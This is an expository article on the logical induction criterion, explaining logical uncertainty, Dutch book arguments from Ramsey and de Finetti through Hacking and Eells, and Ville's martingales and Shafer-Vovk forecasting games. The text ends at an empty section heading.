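# The logical induction criterion and its market formulation

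## Prices as probabilities for sentences not yet proved

Logical uncertainty is a person's uncertainty about a claim that mathematics already settles but that the person has not worked out. For example, the 87,653rd digit of pi is either a 7 or not, but someone who has not computed that far has no reason to favour any of the ten possible digits, so a probability of about 10% seems right. The logical induction criterion is a standard for probabilities of this kind, which it treats as prices in a market.

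*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this sort of uncertainty with uncertainty about the physical world. Its example is a computer with an input wire and an output wire, and an onlooker who knows exactly what program it runs. The onlooker may be unsure of the output because the input depended on a coin toss he did not see. Thinking harder won't help, so he has to find out how the coin landed. Or he may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and he has not done the calculation. In that case he can revise his probability by thinking, without observing anything new about the world.

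We can quickly resolve uncertainty about that particular digit by computing it. Yee's website for *y-cruncher*, his program for computing pi, lists laptops that produce the first 25 million digits in two seconds or less. The record listed there is 314 trillion digits, from a run that the technology site StorageReview finished in November 2025 after 110 days on a single server. The 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is far beyond that. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that if someone were almost sure this digit was a 9 and could give no reason, we would be suspicious of how that person reasons.

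### Sentences, theories and proofs

Logicians use "sentence" as a precise term for a claim written in a formal language, which has a set of symbols and rules for combining them. A sentence is a string of symbols that follows the rules and is definitely true or false once we fix what the symbols refer to. In the language of arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" and "1 + 1 = 3" are both sentences, though the second is false. The string "1 + = 2" is not a sentence because it breaks the rules, and "x > 3" is not one because nothing fixes x. The words "not", "and" and "or" build longer sentences out of shorter ones, while "for every" and "there exists" allow one sentence to cover infinitely many numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one such sentence.

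Claims about computer programs translate into arithmetic too. The claim about pi becomes a sentence that describes a program for computing digits and asserts that its output for position 87,653 is 7. Writing the sentence requires describing the program but not running it. Garrabrant and colleagues stress this point because it matters so much for slow programs, where a sentence a few lines long can concern a calculation that nobody will live to see finished.

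A theory is a set of sentences taken as starting points, the axioms, with rules for inferring further sentences from them. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* includes a practical condition: a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, meets it. Its language has a symbol for zero and a mark ′ for "the next number", so that 1 is 0′ and 2 is 0″. Two of its axioms govern addition:

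x + 0 = x  
x + y′ = (x + y)′

These axioms are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. The second axiom turns 0′ + 0′ into (0′ + 0)′, the first turns 0′ + 0 into 0′, and the result is 0″.

Peano arithmetic gets most of its strength from a further family of axioms, the induction scheme. If a property φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x′)] → ∀x φ(x)

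The property "0 + x = x" holds of 0 by the first addition axiom. If it holds of x, then 0 + x′ = (0 + x)′ = x′, so it also holds of the next number, and induction gives it for all numbers. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine.

A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof, and a sentence is disprovable if its negation is a theorem. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Peano arithmetic, which nearly all mathematicians believe to be consistent, can prove the correct output of any program that finishes. So either the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" or its negation is a theorem, and a long enough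 calculation will show which.

Other sentences have no such guarantee. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic has independent sentences, which it can neither prove nor disprove. One example for Peano arithmetic is the sentence expressing its own consistency, roughly "no proof from these axioms ends in 0 = 1". Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence if it is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. It cannot disprove the sentence either, provided that it proves no false claims that a number with some checkable property exists, because a disproof would amount to a proof that some number encodes a derivation of 0 = 1.

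Independence is relative to a theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, adding an unprovable sentence as an axiom gives a theory that proves it trivially. The enlarged theory, if consistent, has independent sentences of its own.

A machine can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic by working through all possible proofs, but no machine can correctly sort every sentence into theorems and non-theorems. A mathematician who has searched for years without finding a proof or disproof of a sentence may be unable to tell whether it is independent or whether a longer search would succeed. Mathematicians still hold opinions about such sentences, with varying confidence. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's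 bound does not prove the conjecture, and it is hard to say how much it should have raised their credence.

### Counting the steps of a calculation

How much a reasoner can settle by a given day depends on how many steps the calculations take. Computer scientists count elementary steps and ask how the count grows with n, the size of the problem. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 20. A count of 2<sup>n</sup> steps is exponential. It doubles each time n increases by one and eventually exceeds every polynomial.

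| n | n² | 2<sup>n</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 |

A machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes 2,500 steps in a few millionths of a second. It needs about 13 days for 2<sup>50</sup> steps and about 40 trillion years for 2<sup>100</sup>.

Two old methods in arithmetic show the difference. Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division, and the number of divisions is at most about five times the number of digits. If we instead factor a number by trying one possible divisor after another, the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of digits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, nobody knows the factors of some numbers of around 400 digits, and we very probably could not find them with all the computing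 equipment now available. Complexity theorists therefore usually count a calculation as feasible if it takes polynomial time. This standard is rough, since a procedure that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps also runs in polynomial time but would be useless even for n = 10.

In logical induction, the reasoner revises its probabilities once a day, and n is the number of the day. A polynomial-time procedure might have n² or n³ steps available on day n. The limit depends on n itself, not on the number of digits in n, so a limit of n² allows a million steps on day 1,000.

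The digits of pi illustrate what a procedure can do in polynomial time. In Yee's timings on one laptop, computing 25 million digits took 1.95 seconds and computing a billion took 142 seconds, so forty times as many digits took about 73 times as long. That growth is well within a polynomial bound. A procedure with a generous polynomial time limit can therefore compute the nth digit on day n, which would make 10% a poor probability for "the nth digit is a 7". But no known method computes the digit at position 2<sup>n</sup> in a number of steps polynomial in n. In their example, Garrabrant and colleagues say 10% is the right answer for late digits, assuming that no efficient method can guess them.

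### From a probability to a price

A share of a sentence is a contract worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the price is 40 cents. A buyer pays 40 cents, and gains 60 cents if the sentence is true or loses the 40 cents if it is false. If the buyer gives the sentence probability p, the expected gain in cents is

60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40

which is positive when p is above 0.4 and negative when p is below it. Only a person whose probability is exactly 40% expects neither gain nor loss at this price.

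A trader can sell a share without owning one. The seller takes 40 cents now and promises to pay $1 if the sentence turns out to be true. The seller therefore gains 40 cents if the sentence is false and loses 60 cents if it is true, the reverse of the buyer's position. Mathematically, selling is buying a negative number of shares, so a single expression can describe an order that combines purchases and sales. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an order to buy three shares of one sentence at 40 cents and sell two shares of another at 30 cents. It costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents. If both sentences are true, the trader receives $3 for the shares bought and pays $2 on the shares sold, for a net gain of 40 cents. If only the first is true, the trader gains $2.40, and if only the second is true, the trader loses $2.60.

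A trader can also profit before anyone knows whether a sentence is true. Someone who buys a share at 40 cents and sells one at 55 cents a week later gains 15 cents either way, because the two shares cancel. This matters most for independent sentences, since no proof in the theory will ever settle their shares.

In logical induction, the reasoner takes the other side of every trade. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, interprets a probability of 50% on a given day as an offer to buy or sell shares of the sentence at 50 cents each that day. Traders choose whether to buy or sell, so they have reason to buy when the price is too low and to sell when it is too high.

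### The criterion in plain words

Most people can see at once that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with several dozen ones they have to count. Suppose a reasoner prices one sentence of this form each day, with n ones on day n, and always charges 50 cents without counting. A simple trading program can count the ones in about n steps, buy a share when the number is even, and sell a share when it is odd. Every trade gains 50 cents, so the program makes $50 after 100 days, and its total gain grows without limit.

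Suppose the reasoner prices the sentence "the digit of pi at position 2<sup>n</sup> is a 7" at 10 cents on day n. As far as anyone knows, no quickly computable trading rule can make steady money from these prices, because it would have to find a pattern in digits too far out to compute. A constant price of 5 cents, however, could be exploited without insight into any particular digit. If sevens turn up a tenth of the time, a rule that buys every share gains about 5 cents a share on average, and it can limit its risk by waiting for old shares to pay out before buying many new ones.

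The logical induction criterion treats the reasoner's probabilities on each day as prices at which anyone may buy or sell shares in sentences. The reasoner meets the criterion if no trading rule that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. This is weaker than the older requirement that probabilities rule out every "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees the reasoner a loss.

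Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published the criterion in September 2016, together with an algorithm that meets it. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California.

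## Dutch book arguments and the reasoner who knows all logic, 1926 to 1990

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, first stated the Dutch book argument in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". According to *The subjective theory*, he read a large part of it to the Cambridge Moral Sciences Club, and it first appeared in a collection in 1931, the year after he died at 26. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician working independently, dated his own complete account to April 1928 and began publishing in 1930. In 1937 he gave a long statement of his theory in French, known to English readers as *Foresight*.

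Ramsey and de Finetti both held that a probability measures how strongly a particular person believes something. They had to explain how to measure a belief and why the measurements should obey the laws of probability. De Finetti had the person name a price for a contract worth $1 if a sentence is true. An opponent then decided how many contracts to trade and whether to buy or sell them. Because the person did not know whether she would be buying or selling, she had reason to name a price she considered fair. Ramsey instead used a person's preferences among options, with stakes in whatever she ultimately valued. He added that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could "have a book made against him by a cunning better" and would lose in any event.

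Hájek's survey *Dutch Book Arguments* finds that the term "Dutch book" was in print by 1955, with little agreement about its origin. He also points out that the usual story reverses the roles at a racetrack, where the bookie posts the odds and the public chooses the bets. In a Dutch book argument, the person being tested posts the prices and the bookie chooses the bets. Logical induction uses the same arrangement, with the reasoner posting prices and the traders choosing what to buy and sell.

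### The theorem and its converse

Suppose a person prices both A and not-A at 60 cents. A bookie sells her one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares pay her $1 in total and she loses 20 cents. If she had priced both at 40 cents, the bookie would have bought one of each from her for 80 cents, and she would have owed him $1.

Her prices break the laws of probability, three of which matter here. No price can be below zero. A logical truth must cost $1. If two sentences cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" must be the sum of their prices. The Dutch book theorem states that if a person's prices break any of these laws, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that person a loss.

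The proof covers the laws of probability one at a time. A person who prices a sentence at minus 5 cents will pay the bookie 5 cents to take a share from her, and she will also owe him $1 if the sentence is true. If she prices a logical truth at 90 cents, she will sell a share for 90 cents and then owe $1. If she prices it at $1.10, she will buy a share for $1.10 and get only $1 back.

For the law about sums, suppose she prices "the digit is a 1" at 10 cents, "the digit is a 3" at 10 cents, and "the digit is a 1 or a 3" at 25 cents. The bookie sells her a share of the last sentence and buys from her a share of each of the others. She has paid 25 cents and received 20. The later payments cancel, whatever the digit is:

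| The digit | She receives | She pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 on "a 1 or a 3" | $1 on "a 1" |
| 3 | $1 on "a 1 or a 3" | $1 on "a 3" |
| any other | nothing | nothing |

She therefore loses 5 cents in every case. If she had priced "a 1 or a 3" below 20 cents, the bookie would have made the opposite trades.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no Dutch book can be made against prices that obey the laws of probability. Hájek complains that presentations of the argument often leave this half out. Without it, everyone might be open to a sure loss, and the danger would then be no reason to obey the laws. He compares this to death, which is no reason to obey them because it comes to everyone.

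The converse has a short proof for finitely many bets. Let the bets concern sentences A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>k</sub> at prices p<sub>1</sub>, …, p<sub>k</sub>, and list the possible cases, meaning the combinations of true and false that logic allows. If the person's prices obey the laws, they give each case a weight. The weights are never negative, they add up to 1, and the price of each sentence equals the total weight of the cases in which it is true. Write w<sub>i</sub> = 1 if A<sub>i</sub> is true in case w and w<sub>i</sub> = 0 if it is false. If she buys c<sub>i</sub> shares of each sentence, with a negative number for a sale, her gain in case w is

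G(w) = c<sub>1</sub>(w<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) + … + c<sub>k</sub>(w<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>)

The weighted average of w<sub>i</sub> over all cases is p<sub>i</sub>, so the weighted average of G is zero. If she lost money in every case, that average would be negative. So she breaks even or gains in at least one case.

These theorems are about prices, and a conclusion about belief requires further assumptions. The argument assumes a person whose probability for a sentence equals her price for a share of it, and who will buy or sell at that price. It also assumes that she values money in proportion to its amount, and that she will accept together any bets she would accept separately.

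Hájek shows that the argument does not need the cunning bookie of the usual story, who wants her money, knows her prices, and knows no more than she does about the facts in question. She is exposed as long as a ruinous set of bets exists, and even a bumbling bookie who has never seen her prices could stumble on it. Extra knowledge would not give a bookie a Dutch book. If he has seen how a coin landed, he can take her money, but the same bet would have lost him money had the coin landed the other way.

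### A sure loss on a digit of pi

A loss is "sure" if it occurs in every logically possible case, and a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi, is the same in all of them. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is not a 7, and a person who has not computed it pays 10 cents for a share of "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". The share is worthless in every possible case, so this single purchase is a Dutch book and costs her 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, the bookie buys the share from her at that price instead, and she is certain to lose 90 cents. She can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the share at a dollar if the digit is a 7 and at nothing if it is not.

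So the 10% that seemed sensible for an uncomputed digit violates the laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so if the digit is a 7, the sentence "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the digit is a 7" is true. The laws of probability require that when A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7.

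How much a person must know to avoid every Dutch book depends on which cases count as possible. If every assignment of true and false that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" counts, she needs to recognise only the tautologies, which are the sentences that are true under every such assignment. Even this is hard, because fifty unrelated claims have 2<sup>50</sup> combinations of truth values, and no known method recognises every tautology in polynomial time. If the possible cases must also respect arithmetic, she needs to know the digits of pi and whether Goldbach's conjecture is true as well.

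No computer could meet this last demand. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that obey the usual laws and give 1 to every arithmetical truth. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth as "having probability 1", and Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. Any probabilities that a program can compute can be defined by a formula, so no program can compute these. Mercier and colleagues also show that a weaker framework, based on provability rather than truth, allows probabilities that a formula can define but still none that a program can compute.

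Defenders of the argument answer that it describes an ideal. Hájek states that the rationality at issue suits logically omniscient agents, who know every logical truth, and not humans. But this ideal offers little guidance to anyone who falls short of it. A person who prices the digit claim at 10 cents is open to a Dutch book, and so is a person who prices it at 99 cents for no reason. Both prices violate the requirement to avoid all Dutch books, and that requirement gives no reason to prefer the first.

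### Refusing the bets

The assumption of logical omniscience is not the only objection to betting arguments. A person who breaks the laws of probability can avoid losing money by declining to bet, and she may live where nobody offers such bets. Hájek compares the possibility of losing to a bookie to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that possibility, but it alone is hardly a reason to stay away.

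Ramsey had already sketched a reply, which the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt later developed. On this view, the lost money only illustrates a fault that exists before anyone bets. Someone who prices a $1 bet on A and a $1 bet on not-A at 60 cents each values the pair at $1.20, even though the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. She has given the same thing two different values, and this inconsistency remains even if she refuses to bet.

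This is persuasive when she can see at a glance that the two things are the same, but much less so for the digit of pi. If the digit is not a 7, her 10-cent share is equivalent to a worthless piece of paper, but only a long calculation would show it. As Hájek observes, failing to recognise a logical equivalence may be an omission rather than an inconsistency. He cites Susan Vineberg, who doubted in 2001 that the reply works for the law that logical truths cost $1, which is the law at issue with the digit.

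Other critics deny that betting prices reveal beliefs. A person who has 50 cents and needs a dollar for the bus home might spend it all on a one-in-four chance of the dollar, even though she thinks her chances are no better than that. Her price may instead be too low when she bets on an independent sentence. No proof will ever settle the bet, so she may offer very little for it, however firmly she believes the sentence.

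One reply is to state the stakes in units of utility, a measure of how much the person values each outcome. But the standard way of defining utility, which also goes back to Ramsey, derives both a person's utilities and her probabilities from her preferences. If that derivation succeeds, it already justifies the laws of probability, and the betting argument is unnecessary. David Christensen proposed a looser link between beliefs and bets in 1996. In his view, a belief of strength 0.4 makes 40 cents a fair price for someone who cares only about money, whether or not she would pay it. Vineberg objected that "fair" is vague here, and that attempts to make it precise rely on preferences again.

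Dutch book arguments also assume that a person who accepts each bet separately must accept them all together. Hájek gives the case of a man who is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. He might accept either bet alone, but his wife hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes the second worse. The assumption is even harder to defend for infinite sets of bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and that Eve will lose her place in the Garden only if she eats infinitely many. She is better off eating any given piece, whatever else she eats, but eating all of them leaves her worse off than eating none.

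None of this helps the person who priced the digit of pi, because one share was enough to guarantee her loss. The general objection most relevant to this case is Vineberg's, which doubts whether an unseen logical equivalence can make anyone inconsistent. It suggests still using bets to test consistency, but counting fewer sure losses against a person.

### Good, Savage, Hacking and Eells

The British mathematician I. J. Good recognised the problem of omniscience by 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace to him the requirement that a method for assigning probabilities to logical claims be computable.

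A natural way to weaken coherence is to apply each law only once the reasoner has noticed the logical relation it depends on. For example, suppose a program is still running on input 7, and consider the sentences "it will return 0" and "it will return 1". Once the reasoner sees that they cannot both be true, her prices for them should add up to no more than $1, even though she does not yet know what the program will return. Until then, she may charge a full dollar for each. This kind of rule does not determine whether she should charge 50 cents for each or 99 cents for one and 1 cent for the other.

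In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), a talk that opened a discussion with philosophers, the statistician Leonard Savage considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, she must compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize.

Suppose she can buy or sell one share of "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents, and gives the sentence a probability of 10%. If she computes the digit first, she will buy when it is a 7 and gain 90 cents, and otherwise sell and gain 10 cents. Her expected gain is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 cents, so a computation that costs more than 18 cents is not worth doing. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for such costs. He suspected, but could not prove, that trying to include them would lead to paradox. One difficulty is that working out whether a calculation is worth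 its cost requires another calculation, which also has a cost.

Savage would excuse her from computing the digit, but he had no finished rule for what her price should be instead. Garrabrant and colleagues credit him with an early form of the idea that the probability of an unsettled claim should match the rate at which similar claims are true, which gives 10% for the digit. They add that this idea is hard to state formally. The difficulty is that a claim about the 87,653rd digit is similar to claims about all digits, about digits in odd positions, and about digits that follow a particular run of other digits. If the rates differ between these groups, someone has to decide which group to use.

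Ian Hacking changed the definition of a sure loss in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, also from 1967, which quotes Savage's passage about pi. He counts a case as possible if the person has not ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. Someone can know A and know that A implies B without having inferred B, so the case in which B is false is still possible for her. A set of bets shows a fault in her prices only if it loses her money in every case she has not ruled out.

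This gives the right result for the person who paid 10 cents. She has not ruled out that the digit is a 7, so her purchase might still gain 90 cents, and it is no longer a Dutch book. But paying 60 cents each for A and not-A is still a mistake, provided she has noticed that the two cannot both be true. Hacking's standard also becomes stricter as she thinks, and once she has computed the digit, only the correct price meets it.

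The standard is nevertheless very permissive before that point. Suppose a person knows that exactly one of the ten sentences "the digit is a 0" to "the digit is a 9" is true. Her ten prices must add up to $1 and none may be negative. Ten cents for each would pass, and so would 99 cents for the 7 and a ninth of a cent for each of the others. A stricter requirement, which Abner Shimony described in 1955, would stop her from paying a full dollar for a claim that her evidence does not entail, since she could then lose but never gain. It would still allow her to pay 99 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of Hacking's approach in general terms. He relaxes the law about implications until someone has proved the implication, which leaves open what to believe while it is only suspected.

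Ellery Eells criticised Hacking's solution in 1990, in an essay on what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Clark Glymour had raised the problem ten years earlier with an example from physics. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity implies the observed rate, and the result counted strongly in favour of his theory. But if H is the theory and the evidence E already has probability 1, then

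P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H)

and E cannot raise the probability of H at all. One natural explanation is that physicists learned something logical in 1915, namely that the theory implies the observation. A logically omniscient reasoner would have had nothing to learn. Hacking's standard does allow a physicist to be unsure of the implication before the calculation and to revise her opinion afterwards. It does not settle how confident she should have been beforehand, and therefore how much the discovery should move her.

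Eells also discussed at length the requirement that the method be computable. This rules out the reasoner who knows all logic, but it allows some very bad reasoners. For example, a program could price every sentence at 50 cents until it proves or disproves it. It would keep that price for unsettled sentences about the digits of pi long after the pattern of sevens had become obvious.

### Which bookies count

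Suppose a person pays 99 cents for a bet that returns $1 if a digit of pi is a 7, and does this for each of the first thousand decimal places without computing any of them or looking at how earlier bets turned out. By Hacking's standard she has not fallen for a Dutch book, because as far as she has worked out, all of those digits might be 7s. Only 95 of them are, so she pays the bookie $990 and gets $95 back.

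The bookie could have computed the first hundred digits, seen that sevens were rare, and sold her shares in all the rest without knowing any of those remaining digits. But a bookie who takes 10 cents from a more sensible person by happening to sell her a false claim has been lucky once, and his luck would not help him with the next digit.

In the classical argument both bookies count, because a ruinous bet need only exist, so prices of 10 cents and 99 cents both fail. Under Hacking's standard, a bookie counts only if the person could already have foreseen the bookie's profit, and both prices pass. To accept 10 cents and reject 99, a standard has to count some bookies who know more than the person has worked out, but exclude those who win only by luck or by calculations beyond anyone's means. The proposals of Good, Savage and Hacking left open where to draw this line. The 2016 criterion counts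 only traders that run in polynomial time.

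## Judging forecasts by betting against them, 1939 to 2005

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville described a way to measure how much of a gambler's success could be luck. The gambler starts with a fixed sum, say $1, and bets on one event after another at odds that would be fair if the stated probabilities were correct. He may stake everything he has but may never go into debt. If he turns his $1 into $1,000, that is strong evidence against the probabilities, because if they were correct he would have at most one chance in a thousand of ever doing so.

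Ville was criticising Richard von Mises, who had tried in 1919 to define a random sequence of coin tosses. Von Mises required the frequency of heads to settle at a limit, and at the same limit in any subsequence chosen by a "selection rule", which decides whether to include a toss by looking only at earlier tosses. The sequence 010101… fails because a rule that selects every second toss gets only ones. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (Bienvenu and Shen, 2009) restates this requirement as a game. A gambler with unlimited credit bets $1 on each toss he selects and beats the sequence if his average gain per toss does not tend to zero.

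Some obvious successes don't count as wins in that game. If a gambler has $100 after 10,000 tosses, $1,000 after a million, and so on, his fortune grows without limit, but his average gain per toss tends to zero. Ville proved that such cases arise. For any countable list of selection rules, he constructed a sequence of zeros and ones that satisfies von Mises's requirement for every rule on the list, with a limiting frequency of one half, but in which the ones never outnumber the zeros in any initial segment.

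A gambler who suspects this pattern can get rich without borrowing. If the zeros' lead over the ones grows without limit, he can stake the same small sum on zero every time, and his winnings grow with the lead. Otherwise, there is a lowest value that the lead returns to infinitely often. After a certain time the lead never drops below that value, so whenever it reaches that value again, the next toss must be a zero and he can stake everything on it. He doesn't know which case he is in, or the value, or the time, but he can split his dollar into infinitely many accounts, of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and use each to bet on a different guess. The account with the correct guess grows without limit, and no other account can lose more than he put into it.

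The ban on debt is essential to the test. Suppose a gambler stakes $1 on heads and doubles his stake after every loss. He is $1 ahead as soon as heads comes up, and he can then start again. After ten losses in a row, he is down $1,023 and has to stake $1,024. With unlimited credit he would make a steady profit from a fair coin, and the profit would be no evidence that the coin is biased.

### Martingales and Ville's inequality

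Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let m(x) be the gambler's capital after a string of outcomes x. If the coin is fair and he bets at even money, he gains on one outcome exactly what he loses on the other:

m(x) = [m(x0) + m(x1)] / 2

Ville called functions with this property "martingales". His gambler's capital is a martingale that is never negative, and the gambler wins against an infinite sequence if his capital along it is unbounded.

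The probability that such a gambler ever multiplies his starting capital by c is at most 1/c, a result known as Ville's inequality. Suppose he starts with $1 and stops betting as soon as he has at least c dollars. After N tosses there are 2<sup>N</sup> equally likely sequences, and his average capital over all of them is still $1, because each bet leaves the average unchanged. If he has reached c in a fraction f of the sequences, those contribute at least f × c to the average, and the others contribute at least zero. So f × c is at most 1, and f is at most 1/c. This holds for every N.

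A gambler who stakes everything on heads each time has $8 after three heads and nothing after the first tail. His chance of reaching $8 is exactly 1/8, so the bound cannot be improved in general. A more cautious gambler might stake a fifth of his capital on heads each time, multiplying it by 1.2 for each head and by 0.8 for each tail. After 100 tosses with 60 heads he has $7.49, which is weak evidence that the coin favours heads. After 1,000 tosses with 600 heads he has about $556 million. If only 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, he has 13 cents left.

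The bound covers every moment of the game, so the gambler cannot get around it by quitting while he is ahead. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that one divided by the highest capital he has reached so far is an upper bound on a p-value, the usual measure of how surprising data would be if a hypothesis were true.

Ville also proved a converse. A gambler can turn any event that is unlikely under the stated probabilities into a betting strategy that pays well if the event happens. Suppose someone decides to reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair if exactly two of the next three tosses are heads, which has a probability of 3/8 under that hypothesis. The gambler stakes a third of his dollar on heads. If he wins, he has $1.33, skips the second toss, and stakes it all on whichever outcome of the third toss would bring the total to two heads. If he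 loses, he has 67 cents and stakes all his money on heads in each of the remaining tosses. Whenever the event happens, he finishes with $2.67, which is 8/3 of his starting capital.

Some readers missed the point at first. William Feller, reviewing one of Ville's first papers, wrote that Ville had changed von Mises's definition for inexplicable reasons.

### Gamblers limited by computation

Without some restriction on the gamblers, no sequence would pass, because for every sequence of heads and tails there is a strategy that bets everything on the right outcome each time. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church restricted von Mises's selection rules to those that an algorithm can carry out. Bienvenu and Shen remark that he could have restricted Ville's gamblers in the same way, but probably did not realise how important they were.

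Claus-Peter Schnorr studied computable martingales in a book based on his 1970 lectures. He had learned about martingales without reading Ville. A martingale is computable if an algorithm can calculate the gambler's capital after any string of outcomes to any desired precision. Schnorr also studied a larger class, in which the algorithm only has to approximate the capital from below. That class gives the definition of randomness that Per Martin-Löf had published in 1966, but Schnorr thought the class was too broad because he saw no reason to allow approximation from below and not from above.

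A computable gambler who starts with $1 can calculate whether each digit of pi is odd or even, stake everything on the answer at even odds, and have $1,024 after ten digits. This rightly counts against someone who claims that the digits are fair coin tosses, but the same test is unhelpful for judging a reasoner with little time to calculate. Schnorr also wanted to understand sequences that look random even though an algorithm generates them, and his book considered limits on computing resources.

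The computer scientist Jack Lutz based a theory on limits to a gambler's computation in 1992. In *Resource-Bounded Measure*, Lutz (2011) allows a gambler a number of steps polynomial in the number of past outcomes and the precision required. Such a gambler can profit by betting on the nth digit of pi in round n but not, as far as anyone knows, by betting on the digit at position 2<sup>n</sup>.

Lutz wanted to compare the sizes of collections of computational problems. A yes-or-no problem corresponds to an infinite sequence of ones and zeros, with one term for each possible input. In his theory, a collection has measure zero, meaning it is negligibly small, if a single gambler within the limit gets rich on every sequence in it. *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) still starts from this definition.

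One of Lutz's theorems implies that no polynomial-time gambler gets rich on every sequence whose nth term a program can compute in time polynomial in n. The gambler's present capital is the average of his two possible next amounts, so at least one outcome leaves him no richer. A program can simulate him, choose that outcome as the next term, and repeat. His capital then never grows, apart from rounding errors that the program can keep as small as necessary. Anyone who knows a gambler's method and controls the outcomes can defeat him this way, but a forecaster controls only the prices.

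### Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

Ville's inequality, as stated so far, needs a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes. A weather forecaster who announces the chance of rain for the next day has not supplied that much. In their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory on a game that needs only the forecasts actually made. Each round has three moves:

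1. Forecaster announces a price p<sub>n</sub> between 0 and 1 for a share that pays $1 if a certain event happens.
2. Skeptic chooses a number of shares s<sub>n</sub>, which is negative if he sells.
3. Reality decides whether the event happens, so that y<sub>n</sub> is 1 or 0.

Skeptic starts with K<sub>0</sub> = 1, and after each round his capital is

K<sub>n</sub> = K<sub>n−1</sub> + s<sub>n</sub>(y<sub>n</sub> − p<sub>n</sub>)

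His bets must leave him with at least zero whatever the outcome. If he has $1 and the price is 40 cents, he can buy at most 2.5 shares, because that costs all his money. He can sell at most 1⅔ shares, because each share he sells could lose him 60 cents.

*Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), interprets K<sub>n</sub> as how strongly Skeptic has shown that Forecaster is doing a bad job. Skeptic can never lose more than his first dollar, so he cannot reach a large K<sub>n</sub> by borrowing heavily. If the prices are the true conditional probabilities of some random process, Ville's inequality applies as before. But the game does not assume that Reality is random, and Reality may even be trying to make Forecaster look bad.

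Skeptic can enforce a version of the law of large numbers in this game. Suppose he always buys ε shares for each dollar he has, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. His capital after n rounds is the product of the factors 1 + ε(y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>). Since ln(1 + t) is at least t − t² when t is between −½ and ½,

ln K<sub>n</sub> ≥ ε Σ(y<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) − ε²n

If it rains on 60% of 1,000 days and the forecasts average 40%, the sum is 200. With ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is 20 − 10 = 10, so Skeptic has at least e<sup>10</sup> dollars, or about $22,000. He can use half of his starting dollar for this strategy and the other half for selling shares, to profit if the forecasts are too high. A forecaster who keeps Skeptic from getting rich must therefore make forecasts whose long-run average is close to the actual frequency of rain.

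### Calibration and a forecaster who always fails

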